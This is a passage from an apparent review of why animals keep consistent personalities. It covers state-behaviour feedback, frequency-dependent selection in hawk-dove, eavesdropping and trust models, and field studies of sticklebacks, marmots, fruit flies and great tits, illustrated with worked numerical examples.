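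*Rats do not eat alone in public*, a study of food-deprived rats, quotes the rule of thumb that comes out of the model: an animal should go out if its own reserves have fallen below a threshold or if its partner goes out. To see why this preserves the difference, suppose that resting uses 1 unit of energy, feeding adds 3, and an animal has to feed once its reserves are down to 4. These numbers are only an illustration. The lighter animal starts with 4 units and the heavier with 6:

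| Reserves (lighter, heavier) | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If they feed together | 4, 6 | 7, 9 | 6, 8 | 5, 7 | 4, 6 |
| If each feeds only when it has to | 4, 6 | 7, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 7 | 4, 6 |

When the two animals feed together, the lighter one always reaches the feeding threshold first, so it always leads. The heavier one doesn't need food yet, but it follows because company makes the trip safer. It therefore gains as much as the leader, and the difference in their reserves lasts. When each feeds only when it has to, they take turns going out, and their average reserves over the four steps are the same.

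The lighter animal should lead for another reason. *The emergence of leaders and followers in foraging pairs* extends the model to animals of different quality and considers what would happen if the heavier animal decided when to forage. Its lighter partner would often run low on energy before the heavier animal chose to move, and would then have to forage anyway, so the heavier animal would lose control of the timing.

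However, this loop preserves the gap without widening it, so luck can reverse the roles. In the example, if the heavier animal came back from one trip with 3 units less than its partner, it would become the lighter one and lead from then on. Dingemanse and Wolf therefore say the model explains only short-term stability. This fits the rats, because the same animal led throughout a trial but often followed in the next. The model is a poor explanation of boldness that lasts for months.

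Experiments on pairs of sticklebacks show that hunger is only part of the explanation, even in the short term. Nakayama, Johnstone and Manica (2012), in *Temperament and Hunger Interact to Determine the Emergence of Leaders*, watched pairs swim back and forth between a safe covered area and a risky feeding area, before and after feeding one fish of each pair until it was full. Before the meal, when both fish were about equally hungry, the bolder one led. After the shyer fish had eaten, it became less active, while the bolder one went on leading. After the bolder fish had eaten, it started fewer trips, and its shy partner compensated by starting more.

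So changing a fish's state changes who leads, as the model requires. But the fish already differed in boldness when they were equally hungry, and the model does not include such a difference. The experiment also did not test whether following keeps the heavier fish heavy, which would require weighing both fish over many trips.

Leading may also be less dangerous than it looks. In *State-dependent foraging among social fish in a risky environment* (2019), fish in different energetic condition took different risks when they fed within reach of an egret, and these differences affected how much food they got. Yet the egret rarely caught the first fish to leave the refuge. It preferred to attack groups of three or more, and often made its catch in the confusion after a failed first strike. If this is common, a hungry leader faces little extra danger by leading, and a follower may gain less safety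 from company than it does in the model.

### Condition, food and danger

In 2010 Luttbeg and Sih modelled a different loop, in which the stronger animal is the bolder one. Their model is based on state-dependent safety, which means that an animal in good condition is better at escaping predators or fighting them off, so the same feeding trip is less dangerous for it. It can therefore be bolder, and the food it finds keeps it in good condition. A weak animal does better to hide because a predator could easily catch it, even though hiding keeps it weak.

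Whether this produces lasting differences depends on how much food and danger there is. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that every animal can expect one more offspring if it hides. Feeding in the open adds 0.1 offspring where food is plentiful and 0.02 where it is scarce, provided the animal survives. A strong animal is a fifth as likely to die as a weak one:

| | Little danger (strong 1%, weak 5%) | Much danger (strong 4%, weak 20%) |
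|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food | Both should be bold | Only the strong one should be bold |
| Little food | Only the strong one should be bold | Both should be shy |

For example, where food is plentiful and danger is high, a bold, strong animal can expect 0.96 × 1.1 = 1.056 offspring, which is better than 1. A bold, weak animal can expect only 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88.

The two differ only where food and danger roughly match, and Luttbeg and Sih's much fuller model predicts the same pattern. According to the summary in *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments*, individuals differ most at intermediate combinations of food and danger, where the animals that start in better condition stay bolder. Most animals are bold where food is plentiful and danger is low, and most are shy where food is scarce and danger is high.

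The risk of starvation has the opposite effect. In the example, suppose that where food is scarce and danger high, a weak animal has a 30% chance of starving if it hides and none if it goes out to feed. Hiding is then worth 0.7 offspring and going out is worth 0.8 × 1.02, or about 0.82, so the weak animal should go out while the strong one still hides. Only the weak animal gains food, so the gap between them closes. Sih and colleagues expect such negative feedback to dominate in both very good and very bad conditions, and positive feedback to dominate in between.

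Good condition makes some animals safer and others less safe. Larger jumping spiders are better at escaping predators, but blackcaps, small songbirds, are worse at it when they carry more fat. Extra fat puts a blackcap in more danger and reduces its need for food, and both effects should make it cautious while thinner blackcaps catch up. In other species, hunger or asset protection may often outweigh any safety that good condition brings. In *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours*, Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues pooled experiments that changed animals' condition and found that, on balance, animals in poor condition took more risks.

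The threat of starvation can also turn positive feedback between energy and information into negative feedback, so that differences between animals shrink rather than persist. Sih and colleagues describe a model in which an animal can spend time checking other feeding places, some of which are worse. An animal that checks eats less now but feeds better later. When starvation is a remote threat, only animals with large reserves can check without risking a shortfall, so they find the best places and keep their advantage. When starvation is close, the animals with the smallest reserves have to check because they will not get enough food where they are. They then find better food and catch up.

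### Sticklebacks and a plastic heron

Planas-Sitjà and Ioannou (2025), in *State-behaviour feedbacks between boldness and food intake shape escape responses in fish*, measured several parts of such a loop in the same animals. They caught 42 wild three-spined sticklebacks in an English river and tested each fish three times, 48 hours apart. Each fish started in a refuge with plastic plants. Once a door opened, it had 40 minutes to explore a shallow tank with a dish of about 13 bloodworms at the far end. When the fish reached the dish, a camera system triggered a plastic heron that struck toward the food. In two of the three trials the heron struck after about a second, and in the other it struck only after the fish had spent ten seconds at the dish, long enough to eat.

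The researchers measured boldness by how long a fish took to leave the refuge. The repeatability of this measure was 0.37, close to the average for animal behaviour, though with only 42 fish the plausible range ran from 0.03 to 0.62. The eight boldest fish took an average of 25 seconds to leave, while the eight shyest took 24 minutes. Fish that left sooner also ate more, both before and after the attack.

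Among fish that fled the attack, bold ones reacted faster than shy ones that had eaten the same amount, but each extra worm slowed the reaction. Fish that had eaten more also took longer to start moving again afterward, and there was weaker evidence that they were more likely to freeze instead of fleeing. Each worm slowed bold and shy fish about equally, but bold fish ate more worms, so eating reduced their speed advantage. Planas-Sitjà and Ioannou suggest that this could help balance the success of bold and shy fish in the wild.

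The results support one assumption of state-dependent safety, that bold animals are better at escaping, but also show that the food a bold fish gains can make it temporarily less safe. They do not show a complete loop, in which the food a fish ate in one trial would change how bold it was in a later one. The researchers fed all the fish as much as they wanted at the end of each test day, which probably removed most of the difference in food intake before the next trial. The average time the fish took to leave the refuge did not change over the three trials. The bold fish stayed bold even after all the fish had eaten well, so their boldness probably did not depend on that day's meal.

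### Eleven summers of marmots

Petelle, Martin and Blumstein (2019), in *Mixed support for state maintaining risky personality traits in yellow-bellied marmots*, used records from 2002 to 2012 on wild marmots, large burrowing rodents, in the mountains of Colorado. Whenever the team trapped a marmot, they weighed it and noted whether it struggled, chattered its teeth, bit the cage, gave alarm calls or refused to walk into a handling bag. They calculated a score for defensive aggression from 8,990 captures of 1,201 animals. Between 2010 and 2012 they also measured activity and exploration in an open arena, in more than 400 trials with a mirror and more than 400 without one, on nearly 180 animals.

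They compared these behaviours with body mass, summer growth and age. If good condition makes an animal safer, heavier marmots should take more risks. If animals protect their assets, older ones should, because they have less reproduction ahead of them. The team mostly found neither pattern. Heavier marmots were less aggressive when trapped and less active in the open arena, and individual marmots were also less aggressive and less active when they were heavier than their own average. Older marmots were also less aggressive, and less active in the open arena. The effect of mass, but not of age, fits the idea that animals protect their assets.

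The team looked for feedback by checking whether animals with a high average score for a behaviour also increased it more, or reduced it less, as their state changed. A positive correlation means that the animals' reaction norms diverge, and a negative one means that they converge. For activity and exploration, all four correlations with mass were strongly negative, between −0.74 and −0.99. For defensive aggression they were positive, at 0.29 with mass and 0.35 with age. Marmots that started out more aggressive therefore differed more from the rest as they grew older and heavier, while differences in activity and exploration shrank as the animals gained mass.

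This is mixed evidence at best that positive feedback maintains personality. The figures for activity and exploration rest on an average of fewer than three trials per animal, so correlations close to −1 are less reliable than they look. The analysis also tests only half of the loop. It shows how behaviour changes with state, but not whether aggressive marmots gain more mass because they are aggressive. Age can't be part of a loop, since behaviour doesn't change an animal's age. The growing differences in aggression with age could come from feedback with some other state, such as experience of being trapped, or from a genetic programme that unfolds over a marmot's life.

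Petelle and colleagues also suggest that differences between individuals in state and behaviour may have grown over many generations and since levelled off. Sih and colleagues describe how this could happen in the hawk-dove game. If nothing else evolves with aggression, animals that switch between hawk and dove do best. But suppose that metabolic capacity also evolves, and that a high capacity takes a lot of energy to maintain but helps an animal win fights. Aggressive animals then benefit from a high capacity because they win enough food to sustain it, and peaceful ones benefit from a low capacity because they need less energy. The population ends up with consistently aggressive animals that have a high capacity and consistently peaceful ones that have a low capacity. Researchers who follow individuals for a few years might see no feedback in such a population, because the differences have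 already stopped growing.

### When practice pays off

*Developmental feedbacks and the emergence of individuality* (Ehlman, Scherer and Wolf, 2022) models a state that consists only of past behaviour. A young animal lives in one of two environments but doesn't know which. In each of 20 steps it practises one of two skills, for example two ways of finding food. Only practice at the skill that suits its environment is useful, and the animal can't undo a step.

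Before each step the animal gets a cue about its environment, but the cue is correct only 55% of the time. An animal that starts with even odds should put the chance of environment A at 55% after one cue for A and at about 60% after two. A cue for B cancels one cue for A. Over 20 steps, about a quarter of animals will get more wrong cues than right ones. The researchers calculated the best choice for every combination of beliefs and past practice, then simulated animals making those choices.

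The result depends on how the value of a skill increases with practice. Suppose an animal has one step left and has practised skill A 12 times and skill B 7 times. If returns accelerate, so that the value of a skill is, say, the square of the number of useful steps, another step of A adds 13² − 12² = 25 in environment A, and another step of B adds 8² − 7² = 15 in environment B. The animal should practise A as long as it thinks the chance of environment A is above 15/40, or 37.5%, even if it has come to think that environment B is somewhat more likely. If returns diminish, as with the square root of the number of steps, the next step of A adds less than the next step of B, and the animal should practise A only if it is at least 56% sure of environment A. If each step adds the same value, past practice doesn't affect the choice, and the animal should practise the skill suited to the environment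 it thinks is more likely.

The simulated animals behave as the square and square root examples suggest. With accelerating returns, they specialize early and stick to their choice. The population splits into two groups of specialists, even though many animals in different groups have similar beliefs about their environment. With diminishing returns, they switch often between the two skills and end up as similar generalists. When every step is worth the same, the population also spreads out, but without feedback from past practice. The split and uniform populations have roughly the same average degree of specialization, so a researcher who measured only the average would miss the difference.

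The split begins when misleading cues lead a few animals to practise the wrong skill early on, and accelerating returns then turn those mistakes into a lasting difference. If the cues were very reliable, nearly all the animals would learn where they were and practise the same skill. Because the split starts with mistakes, the two groups do not do equally well, unlike hawks and doves at their equilibrium. In the published simulations all the animals live in the same environment, so those that specialize in the wrong skill have wasted most of their effort through bad luck, even though they followed the best rule available.

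Only half of the loop is a result of the model, though Ehlman and colleagues present all of it as one. Natural selection in the model determines whether past practice affects the next choice, but behaviour affects state by definition, because the state is a count of past choices. The model also assumes that animals can't undo practice, which guarantees that differences in state last. An animal that forgot unused skills could change its behaviour later, and the model does not show whether the split would last in that case.

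Biologists can still test the model without knowing which hormone or organ is involved. If it is right, skills that become beneficial only after long practice should produce distinct specialists, while animals should stay much alike in skills that benefit them quickly. Fighting may be one of the slow skills, if an animal needs many contests before it wins often enough to benefit. Practice at responding to changes in the surroundings could likewise make some animals lastingly more responsive than others.

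### How to test a whole loop

The studies of sticklebacks and marmots each measured some of the links between state and behaviour, but none traced an effect through the full feedback loop. Dingemanse and Wolf proposed changing animals' state and measuring their behaviour. Sih and colleagues recommend doing this, then tracking both state and behaviour over time. If the feedback is positive, the animals should keep their new behaviour after the researchers stop intervening, whereas if it is negative, they should return to their old state and behaviour.

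Salamander larvae would suit such an experiment. In some species, larvae with wide mouths eat smaller larvae, grow faster on this rich diet and can then eat still more of them. Researchers could give some larvae extra food until they are larger than the rest, then measure body size and cannibalism every day until the larvae turn into adults. They could also add dragonfly larvae, which hunt the salamanders, to some of the tanks. A 2011 study by Kishida and colleagues, which relied on natural differences in size, found that the threat from predators suppresses the loop, apparently because frightened larvae move less and meet fewer victims. Changing both size and danger could show whether the same loop runs without predators and stops when they are present.

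Common laboratory practices can hide a feedback loop between behaviour and bodily condition. To compare behaviour on equal terms, researchers often keep all animals in the same social setting or correct statistically for body size and energy reserves. If size and reserves are part of the loop, these corrections remove the differences that the researchers should be measuring. Feeding animals equal meals between tests can do the same.

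A difference may outlast the intervention without behaviour preserving it, because some states change slowly. Fattened animals might stay fat for weeks whatever they did. To rule this out, an experiment needs a second group of fattened and unfattened animals whose food does not depend on their behaviour, for instance because every animal gets the same ration however boldly it searches. If the difference lasts just as long in that group, the loop is not needed to explain it. Behaviour is maintaining the difference if it disappears in that group but persists among animals that have to find their own food.

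## Types that do better when rare: responsive and unresponsive animals

Feedback between behaviour and state can keep two animals different for life, but it does not explain why the better type does not replace the worse one over many generations. Negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does better when it is rare, can explain this, as in the hawk-dove game. It also acts in some foraging groups, where "producers" look for food and "scroungers" eat what others have found. As scroungers become more common, more of them compete for each find, so each gets less food.

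This does not fully explain personality, because every animal could still switch between the two behaviours at random, as described in section 1. Simulations in Wolf's thesis suggest that this is what usually happens. Populations of 5,000 animals played the hawk-dove game with payoffs that make 30% hawk the stable level. One population started with only hawks, one with only doves, and one with the stable mixture of lifelong hawks and lifelong doves. In all three, each animal ended up playing hawk about 30% of the time, apart from small differences due to mutation and chance. Selection removed the lasting types from the third population and did not produce them in the other two. For types to last, something else must make it worthwhile for an animal to keep its role.

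### A choice between two patches

The best-known attempt to fill the gap concerns responsiveness, the tendency to gather cues about current conditions and adjust behaviour to them. Some rats and mice quickly form a routine in a maze, ignore small changes to the maze and do badly when its layout changes. Others form no routine and cope better with a new layout. In *Evolutionary emergence of responsive and unresponsive personalities*, Wolf, van Doorn and Weissing (2008) asked why both kinds of animal exist and why an individual would remain the same kind.

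In their main example, animals choose between two patches of food. The amount of food in each patch depends on conditions, which we can call wet and dry, and the two are equally likely:

| | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dry | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The animals in a patch share its food equally, so each gets the amount in the table divided by the share of the population that goes there. A responsive animal finds out whether conditions are wet or dry and goes to the better patch, but finding out reduces its gain by 0.2, for instance through the time or energy it uses. An unresponsive animal avoids this loss but has to choose in the same way whatever the conditions.

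If no animal responds, 55% choose the first patch, because it holds 55% of the food on average. An animal there gets 1.45 in wet conditions and 0.55 in dry ones, while an animal in the second patch gets 0.44 in wet conditions and 1.56 in dry ones. Both patches provide 1 on average, but a single responsive animal would get 1.45 in wet conditions and 1.56 in dry ones. Its average gain of about 0.5 is more than the 0.2 lost by being responsive, so responsive animals spread.

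As responsive animals spread, they crowd whichever patch is better. If half the animals responded and the rest chose the first patch 60% of the time, 80% of the population would be in the first patch when it was wet and 30% when it was dry. Every animal would then get 1 in either patch, and knowing the conditions would give no advantage. The stable share of responsive animals must therefore be between zero and half.

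### Finding the balance

Responsive and unresponsive animals coexist when the benefit of responding equals its downside. Unresponsive animals use both patches, so the two must be equally good for them on average. The first patch's advantage in wet conditions must therefore equal the second's in dry conditions. An unresponsive animal is in the worse patch half the time and a responsive one never is, so the benefit of responding is half that advantage. A benefit of 0.2 requires an advantage of 0.4.

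If f is the share of animals in the first patch, this gives one equation for each condition:

Wet: 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f) = 0.4

Dry: 0.7/(1 − f) − 0.3/f = 0.4

In the solutions, about 72% of the animals are in the first patch in wet conditions and 40% in dry ones. Unresponsive animals spread themselves the same way in both, so the difference is due entirely to responsive animals, which make up 32% of the population. In dry conditions only unresponsive animals are in the first patch, so each must choose it about 58% of the time for it to hold 40% of the population.

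In simulations with 5,000 animals, populations reached this mixture whether they started with only responsive animals or with none. Both types persist in this example if responding subtracts more than 0 but less than 0.5 from an animal's gains. The range is narrower when conditions are more predictable. If it were wet 90% of the time, the first animal to respond would gain only 0.24, so subtracting 0.3 would keep responsive animals from spreading.

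At the equilibrium, each animal gets about 0.94 on average after subtracting what animals give up to respond, whereas each would get 1 in a population without responsive animals. The amount of food is the same in both conditions, so responding only moves food from one animal to another, and whatever animals give up to respond is a loss to the population. As in the hawk-dove game, a stable mixture is not necessarily good for the animals in it.

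In the model, animals are either fully responsive or not responsive at all. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that if animals could check their surroundings more or less thoroughly, the population might settle on a single intermediate degree. Whether it split into types instead would depend on how the fitness gains and losses from checking increase with thoroughness, much as the split between thorough and superficial explorers in the 2007 model depends on how much fitness animals lose by exploring.

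### Why a small saving is enough

Nothing in the model so far requires the same animals to respond each time, so it has a second stage in which the animals play the hawk-dove game. An injury reduces an animal's payoff by 10, and the prize is worth either 2 or 8 with equal probability. A responsive animal finds out the value and plays hawk for the large prize and dove for the small one. Finding out again reduces its payoff by 0.2, or by only 0.1 if it also responded when it chose a patch.

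Being responsive plausibly gets easier when an animal repeats the same task, because practice makes it better at reading cues. It is less obvious why experience with patches would help in a fight. The paper suggests that some of the effort, such as keeping watch, may be common to different situations, that skill in reading cues may carry over, or that information about one situation may be useful in another.

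To see what the saving does, we need the benefit of responding in the second stage. If h is the share of hawks, a hawk does better than a dove by (V − 10h)/2, where V is the value of the prize. If a share q of the population responds, h is higher by q when the prize is large. The hawk's advantage therefore differs by (8 − 2 − 10q)/2, or 3 − 5q, between the two prizes. The benefit of responding is a quarter of this difference:

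benefit = 0.75 − 1.25q

If every animal lost 0.2 by responding, the population would be stable with 44% responding, because the benefit of responding would then also be 0.2. Every animal would do equally well whether it responded or not, so it would not matter which animals made up the 44%.

Now suppose that responding subtracts only 0.1 from the payoff of experienced animals. When the benefit is 0.2, they make a net gain of 0.1 by responding, so all of them should respond. Inexperienced animals still gain nothing by responding, and only make up the rest of the 44%. The advantage of experience also makes responding in the first stage more worthwhile, so the share of responsive animals there rises from 32% to 42%. All of these animals respond again in the second stage, compared with about 4% of the others.

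A much smaller reduction in cost has nearly the same effect. If experience reduced the cost by only 0.001, 32% would respond in the first stage, and all of them would respond again, compared with 17% of the others. This is because inexperienced animals do exactly as well by responding as by not responding, so even a tiny reduction makes responding the better option for experienced ones.

This result describes an equilibrium that real populations may not reach. An animal that ignores a saving of 0.001 loses almost nothing, so selection against such animals would be very weak, and chance or errors could easily hide the pattern. The published simulation used the larger saving, which halves the cost. The model also covers only two decisions and assumes the benefit of experience lasts from the first to the second. If animals forgot what they had learned, the difference between them could disappear.

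Dingemanse and Wolf point out that the argument should apply beyond responsiveness, to any repeated choice between two actions, if each is better when rare and animals improve at an action by repeating it. Hawks that become better fighters, or producers that become better at finding food, should therefore keep their roles. Dingemanse and Wolf also mention a study that applied the 2008 model to differences in responsiveness among wild pike.

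### Correlations that change sign

In this model, patch choice and aggression can go together even though neither affects the other and no gene or hormone links them. When the first patch is rich and the prize is large, all the responsive animals choose the first patch and play hawk. Unresponsive animals do each of these things only some of the time, so across the population, animals in the first patch are more likely to fight. If the prize is small, the responsive animals in the first patch play dove instead, and the correlation becomes negative. With the values used above, the correlations between choosing the first patch and fighting are roughly as follows:

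| | Large prize | Small prize |
|---|---|---|
| First patch is richer | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second patch is richer | −0.33 | 0.33 |

If the first patch is also the more dangerous one, choosing it counts as bold, and the link between boldness and aggression in the table reverses from place to place. Wolf and colleagues compare this with sticklebacks, but the resemblance is only partial. Boldness and aggression go together in stickleback populations that face many predators but not in populations that live in safety. The model predicts that in some places the bold animals should be the less aggressive ones, and finding this would be much stronger evidence for the model.

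A syndrome is a correlation between animals' average behaviours, so these correlations count as one only if animals live under one set of conditions for a long time, as they do in the simulations. If the same animals experienced all four combinations of conditions equally often, responsive and unresponsive animals would each fight for half the prizes, and their average boldness and aggression would be unrelated.

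In the model, responsive animals vary less than unresponsive ones while conditions stay the same. They make the same choice every time, whereas unresponsive animals choose at random. Responsive animals' ability to adjust shows only when conditions change. Unresponsive animals may also be consistent if switching patches puts them at a disadvantage. They gain nothing on average by switching, so each should keep to its first choice. They would then have fixed habits like those of the routine-forming rats and mice, with some always in the first patch and others always in the second.

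### Small differences that decide who does what

An animal may also keep its role even if experience doesn't make that role easier. In *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli*, Cavailles, Kuzmics and Grube (2025) illustrate their model with three fish-eating birds and two feeding places. One place always has 4 fish, while the other has 2 on poor days and 8 on good days. In the stable arrangement, one bird always goes to the steady place, one always goes to the variable place, and the third checks the variable place and feeds there only on good days. On poor days, two birds share the 4 fish and the other gets 2, so each eats 2. On good days, one bird gets the 4 fish and the other two share 8, so each eats 4.

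In a large population where checking costs almost nothing, the shares depend only on how much food the variable place has compared with the steady one. If it has λ times as much on poor days and η times as much on good days, the shares are:

always at the steady place: 1/(1 + η)

always at the variable place: λ/(1 + λ)

responsive: (η − λ)/((1 + η)(1 + λ))

In the example, λ is 0.5 and η is 2, so each share is one third. If η rose to 3, making good days even better, a quarter of the birds would always use the steady place, a third would always use the variable place, and about 42% would respond. How often good days occur doesn't affect these shares as long as birds lose nothing by checking. An experiment with bird feeders could test these predictions.

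A less obvious prediction is that more birds should respond when the cue is less reliable. If each bird misreads it 10% of the time, independently of the others, the share of responsive birds rises from 33% to about 42%. Some responsive birds now go to the wrong place, so it takes more of them to move enough birds to the right one. This holds only until one of the unresponsive groups has no birds left.

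In a version where the variable place can have any amount of food, each bird has its own threshold for going there. When the variable place has y times as much food as the steady one, the share of birds willing to go is y/(1 + y). A third would go if it had half as much, half if it had the same amount, and two thirds if it had twice as much. The population therefore has a continuous range of responsiveness instead of a few distinct types.

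In all these versions, the birds could swap roles every day without any of them losing food. Cavailles and colleagues argue that small individual differences prevent this. If one bird nests slightly nearer the steady place and another is slightly better at judging the variable one, each has a reason to prefer a particular role. Because the roles are otherwise equally good, even a tiny difference determines which one a bird takes, and the share of birds in each role stays almost the same. Birds keep their roles for as long as the differences last, which might be one season for nest position and a lifetime for cognitive ability.

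This explains a large difference in behaviour by a small difference in state, which itself needs explaining. The small difference has to last and to affect behaviour more than conditions that change from day to day. For example, if hunger affects a bird's choice more than an extra minute of flight does, birds will still swap roles. Cavailles and colleagues suggest that the relevant differences may be too small to measure, which could be why studies find only weak links between state and personality. But then failing to find such a difference would not count against the model. Researchers could test the model by changing a difference themselves, for example by moving the steady food source closer to some nests and seeing whether those birds change roles.

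### Consistency under observation

An animal may benefit from being consistent because others then know what to expect of it. Section 1 described a possible rule for contests, in which animals give way to opponents that fought last time and attack those that did not. This rule is useless if all animals fight at random with the same probability, so it is not obvious how it could become established.

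Dall, Houston and McNamara (2004) proposed a verbal answer in *The behavioural ecology of personality*. If animals already differ a little in how often they fight, it is useful to watch them, and once some animals are watching, it is useful to be consistent. Wolf, Van Doorn and Weissing (2011) formalised this argument in *On the coevolution of social responsiveness and behavioural consistency*. Wolf's thesis contains an earlier version of the model with full proofs.

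In the model, ordinary animals each have a fixed probability of playing hawk, whoever the opponent is. "Eavesdroppers" instead look at what the opponent did in its last contest and do the opposite. Before subtracting the cost of watching, an eavesdropper that appears in a stable population of ordinary animals gains, per contest,

gain = (D/2) × variance in the probability of playing hawk

where D is again the cost of an injury. If all animals have the same probability, the variance is zero and watching is a waste of effort. With the payoffs from section 1 (V = 2 and D = 10), the stable level is 20% hawk. Suppose half the animals fight in 10% of their contests and the other half in 30%. The variance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so an eavesdropper gains 0.05 per contest, even though a single past contest reveals little about an opponent. If a fifth of the animals always fought and the rest never did,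 the gain would be 0.8.

Eavesdroppers change which ordinary animals do best. Against an eavesdropper, an animal that always fights gets 2 per contest, because the eavesdropper always gives way. An animal that never fights gets 0. One that fights at random 20% of the time does worse than both, averaging −0.4, because most of its fights come just after a peaceful contest, when the eavesdropper has decided to attack. Selection therefore favours the extremes, which increases the variation among animals and makes eavesdropping more worthwhile.

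Eavesdroppers do not take over, because in a population made up only of eavesdroppers they would fight each other so often that their average payoff would be −0.25, while an animal that always fought would get 2. The population ends up with lifelong hawks, lifelong doves and eavesdroppers. If watching reduces an eavesdropper's payoff by 0.1 per contest, the population is about 29% hawks, 25% doves and 46% eavesdroppers, and each type averages about 0.25, compared with 0.8 in the simple game without eavesdroppers. In one of the thesis's simulations, eavesdroppers could arise by mutation only after 30,000 generations. Until then, each animal decided at random whether to fight, with a similar probability across animals. Afterwards, the animals that did not eavesdrop split into hawks and doves.

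The model explains how slight consistency can grow into strong consistency, but it assumes some consistency from the start. Each ordinary animal has its own fixed probability of fighting in every contest. Without this assumption, an eavesdropper could learn nothing from an animal's past behaviour. The thesis suggests that chance would sometimes create enough consistency to start the process, but its simulations do not test this. The argument also requires that being predictable is an advantage, which is not always true. An animal dodging a predator, for example, does better if the predator cannot guess its next move.

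### Trust and cheating

Observation can also maintain differences in trustworthiness. McNamara, Stephens and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, modelled a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. In one version, both players get 0.56 if the first does not trust the second. If the first does, the second can cooperate, which gives both 0.77, or cheat, which gives the cheat 1 and the other nothing. When first players have no information about second players, second players evolve to cheat if trusted and first players evolve never to trust them, so both get 0.56 instead of the 0.77 they could have had.

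The model lets first players pay a small cost, here 0.04, to see two of the other player's earlier decisions. Some first players trust everyone, some trust no one, and some look first. Second players differ in a heritable probability of cooperating. Suppose, as an illustration, that 48% of first players trust everyone and 52% trust only those that cooperated both times. A second player can then expect the following:

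| Probability of cooperating | Meeting a player that trusts everyone | Meeting a player that looks first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 96% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

A player that always cheats does well against those that trust everyone, and a player that nearly always cooperates does well against those that look before trusting. A player that cheats half the time does worse than either. Players that trust no one treat all three alike, so they do not affect the comparison. Selection can therefore keep both cheats and mostly trustworthy players in the population, and this mix makes looking worth the effort.

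Two distinct types appeared in the simulations only when first players could see at least two earlier decisions. In some cases the population cycled instead of settling. When most second players were trustworthy, first players that trusted everyone spread, which allowed cheats to spread. First players that trusted no one then became more common until trustworthiness increased again. The more decisions first players could see, the more often the simulations produced either two types or unstable populations.

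McNamara and colleagues see this as a possible reason why people differ so much in economic experiments on cooperation, in which some participants cooperate consistently and others exploit them. But they assume consistency, since each player in their model keeps the same probability of cooperating for life. Their model explains why trustworthy players and cheats can coexist, whereas the eavesdropping model also explains why animals that act at random should lose out to consistent ones.

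### Rovers and sitters

The clearest experimental evidence that an advantage to being rare can maintain two types of behaviour comes from the "rover" and "sitter" fruit fly larvae mentioned in section 1. Rovers travel farther than sitters while feeding, mainly because of their variant of a gene called *foraging*. According to Wolf and colleagues, a 2007 study by Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that each variant does best when it is rare.

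It is less certain that this advantage of rarity maintains both types in the wild. *Aggressive behaviours, food deprivation and the foraging gene* treats it as established, but *'Foraging' for a place to lay eggs* says that biologists know little about how rovers and sitters live in nature and leaves the role of frequency dependence to future work. *How Social Experience and Environment Impacts Behavioural Plasticity in Drosophila* also describes how rovers became more common over several generations in crowded laboratory populations. Because crowding can make a type spread even without an advantage of rarity, an experiment on rarity has to vary the share of rovers while keeping the total number of larvae the same.

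The gene affects egg-laying and fighting as well as how far larvae travel. Adult rovers lay a larger proportion of their eggs on poor food than sitters do. They also fight more offensively and move more quickly from approaching an opponent to holding and boxing it. One gene therefore links foraging and aggression, as the constraints view of personality would predict. The study of aggression suggests that the combination may also be useful, because an aggressive fly might take over new patches of food more easily.

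The larvae support only one step in models of lasting behaviour, by showing that an advantage to rare types can act on a real difference in behaviour. A larva is a rover or a sitter because of its genes, so it does not need practice, an audience or a small difference in state to keep it in its role. The experiment therefore cannot show why animals that can switch would stop switching. It also does not explain why a gene that made each larva rove part of the time has not replaced both variants, as the mixed strategy did in Wolf's simulations.

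Rovers and sitters do not match the responsive and unresponsive animals of the 2008 model either, because both types respond to some extent and differ only in degree. According to *Adaptation of Drosophila larva foraging in response to changes in food resources*, larvae adjust their speed, pauses and turns to the quality and distribution of food, and the gene changes how strongly they do so.

A closer test would use animals that can learn either role, such as birds that can search for food or scrounge. Researchers could let birds practise one role, then put them into new groups with different numbers of searchers and scroungers. If practice fixes the roles, birds should tend to keep them even in groups where both roles bring in the same amount of food. If frequency dependence acts alone, the groups should return to the same mixture, but a bird's earlier role should not predict its new one.

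## Great tits in the wild under changing selection

Different types may also persist in a population because conditions vary. If fast explorers do better in some years or woods and slow explorers do better in others, this may keep either type from replacing the other. Biologists have studied this possibility closely in great tits because they can test a bird in the room with five artificial trees (section 1) and then follow it in the wild for the rest of its life.

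Great tits in these woods do not migrate. Males defend territories for much of the year, but in winter the birds gather in flocks, where males have priority over females at food. In spring, researchers put numbered rings on the parents and young in the nest boxes. An adult that breeds again the next year has survived, and a ringed nestling that returns to breed counts as a "recruit".

### Rich and poor beech winters

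In a study published in 2004, Dingemanse and three colleagues followed the birds of Westerheide, a Dutch wood with about 600 nest boxes, through three winters. Great tits eat beechnuts in winter, and beech trees produce many nuts in some years and hardly any in others. The winter of 2000–01 was rich in nuts, while the winters before and after it were poor. The table shows which birds tended to do best:

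| | The two poor winters | The rich winter |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of males | Slow explorers | Fast explorers |
| Survival of females | Fast explorers | Slow explorers |
| Number of recruits per mother | Intermediate explorers | Both extremes |

The number of recruits followed a similar pattern for fathers, but it was not statistically significant. Among the 44 pairs from the rich year in which the team had tested both partners, those with two fast or two slow explorers had the most recruits.

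Dingemanse suggests that competition explains the survival results. In a poor winter, females, which rank low, have to compete for scarce food, so aggressive, fast-exploring females have an advantage. After a rich winter, more birds survive to spring and males face more rivals for their territories, so aggressive males are more likely to keep theirs. When competition is weaker, aggression does more harm than good and slow explorers survive better.

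The explanation fits the pattern, but it is based on a single rich winter, so anything else unusual about 2000–01 could also have reversed selection. The samples were also small, with between 36 and 78 birds of each sex per year. The team probably missed some of the young of fast explorers, which settle farther from home. This bias is a less serious problem because it was present in all years and cannot explain why selection changed.

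Similar reversals may occur in other species. Dingemanse cites a study of bighorn sheep in which bold ewes survived better than shy ones in years of heavy predation, but not in other years.

### Changing what a bird has to lose

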